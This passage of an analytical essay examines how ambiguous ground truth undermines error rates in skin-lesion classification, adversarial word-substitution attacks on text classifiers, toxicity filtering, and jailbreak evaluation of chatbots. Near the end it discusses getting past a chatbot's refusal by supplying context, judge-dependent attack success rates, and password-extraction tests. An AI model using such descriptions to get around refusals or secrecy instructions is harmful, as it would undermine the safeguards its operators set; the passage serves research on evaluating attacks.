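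The results make false negatives hard to count. A hospital wants to know a classifier's false-negative rate, the share of high-risk cases it misses, but for many patients the doctors' lists include both high-risk and low-risk conditions. Suppose that 10 cases are clearly high-risk and 10 are doubtful, and that a classifier flags 9 of the clear ones and 2 of the doubtful ones. If none of the doubtful cases is high-risk, it has missed 1 of 10 high-risk cases (10%) and raised two false alarms. If all of them are, it has missed 9 of 20 (45%) and raised none. Stutz and colleagues observe that accuracy on high-risk cases is not well defined when it is uncertain which cases those are.

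They also discussed the most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive images, and only a little to doctors' mistakes. An informal discussion with two people is weak evidence, but if they are right, larger panels would not help much with these cases.

Doctors sometimes disagree even about whether an image is good enough to judge. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had seen, but all three considered the photographs usable in only 318. Gaps in how the dataset recorded the doctors' lists reduced these to 78. The doctors were less confident on those 78 than on the 240 that dropped out. A false-negative rate measured on the 78 cases would be weak evidence about the other 638.

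Since panels are expensive, some researchers try to account for disagreement without one. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts a classifier's confidence using only majority labels. On skin images, this reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual reliability from 18.7% to 9.3% for one network, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for another. The nine "dermatologists" per image were simulated, and their disagreement depended on the type of lesion rather than the particular photograph, so the test could not show whether the method can identify a borderline mole.

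### Sentences that change their meaning

Some changes to a text are invisible, but many attacks replace words that readers can see. Keeping the original label in a test is then correct only if readers still understand the sentence the same way. Suppose a review calls a film "funny" and an attack program replaces the word with "laughable", which a thesaurus might list as a synonym. A classifier that changes its answer from "positive" to "negative" has classified the new sentence correctly, but the test records a successful attack.

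In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. The new sentences often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. The researchers then asked readers how similar two sentences had to be for the meaning to survive, and tightened the attacks' similarity limits to match. The attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

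*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tests and had people check the results. Around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or misled the people too. "Misled" is questionable, because it assumes that the original label is still right. If most careful readers now take a review to be negative, it is hard to see what could still make it positive. The benchmark keeps only the examples that passed this check, and language models still did far worse on those than on unaltered text. The models are therefore vulnerable, but attack success rates greatly exaggerate how vulnerable they are when nobody has checked the examples.

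The remedy here is to ask people about the altered input, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits. Doing so shows that many supposed false positives and false negatives are correct answers. It works less well where readers also disagree about the original text.

### Toxic comments

Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments, meaning rude or hateful ones that might drive people out of a discussion. Readers disagree a great deal about which comments are toxic. Stutz and colleagues say that a significant share of cases is uncertain in toxicity classification, as in dermatology.

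In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how a classifier's score changes when its answers are compared with each person's settled opinion instead of the majority's. They estimated how consistently each person labels to separate settled opinions from slips. On a toxicity task, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5, so about half of the classifier's apparent lead over guessing came from ignoring the people who were outvoted.

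If six out of ten readers call a comment toxic and its writer changes a word so that the filter lets it through, the six would say the change caused a false negative, while the other four would say it corrected a false positive. A biopsy could show which side was right about the mole, but there is nothing further to examine in the comment, so a label of "60% toxic" may be a complete description of it. Labels that record how opinions are distributed therefore suit toxicity better than they suit cancer.

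The website must still either show the comment or hide it. It could adopt a rule, such as hiding every comment that at least a third of readers call toxic. The toxic class would then have a definite meaning, and an attacker who got this comment past the filter would have caused an error. The website can ask only a sample of readers, so some doubt would remain. If 60% of all readers consider the comment toxic, about 5% of panels of ten would still have fewer than a third of their members call it toxic. A larger panel reduces this sampling error, but it cannot test the rule itself. A website that set the limit at two thirds would count the filter's decision to show the same comment as correct.

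### Harmful answers from language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a chatbot is a kind of detector. Refusing a harmless question is a false positive, and answering a harmful one is a false negative. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is dangerous might get a refusal, explain that she works on a ward, and get an answer. If she is telling the truth, she has corrected a false positive. If someone else typed the same words with bad intentions, the chatbot's answer would be a false negative. As with Slee's grey dots, the text alone does not show which has happened.

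Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a successful attack, already hard to define for image classifiers, is even harder to define for language models. An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, so a researcher can at least state precisely what counts as success, even if the assumption that the altered image still belongs to the same class sometimes fails. A language model can write almost anything, and no agreed rule fixes which texts are harmful. Researchers rely on people or other language models to judge, so an attack's reported success rate depends on the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research could pass without meaningful progress.

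A judge's errors can affect an attack's reported success rate more than the attack itself does. Suppose a written rule settles what is harmful, and 20 of 1,000 answers break it. A judge who recognises 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others will report 18 + 98 = 116 harmful answers, an attack success rate of 11.6% when the true rate is 2%. Researchers can use the rule to check the judge on a sample and correct the figure. If there is no rule, they can't tell whether the judge was wrong about the 98 or just stricter than someone else would have been. They also can't compare two attacks if a strict judge assessed one and a lenient judge the other.

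*STABLEVAL* (2026) partly addresses disagreement between judges. It estimates how strict and how reliable each judge is, whether a person or a language model, and keeps the remaining uncertainty about each item instead of forcing a verdict. This should make comparisons between attacks fairer, since an attack is no longer penalised for being assessed by a strict judge. The method also identifies answers on which judges are intrinsically divided. But knowing that one judge is stricter than another does not show whose standard is correct, so the method can stabilise an attack's success rate without settling what should count as a success.

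Some attacks on language models have a goal that a program can check, so deciding whether they succeeded doesn't depend on expert agreement. If a company gives a chatbot a password and tells it to keep the password secret, anyone can search the output for the password. That test is as definite as running a PDF file to see whether it does harm. But such tests cover only a small part of what people mean by a harmful answer. Judging the rest still requires either a rule that someone is prepared to defend or a report of how the judges divided.
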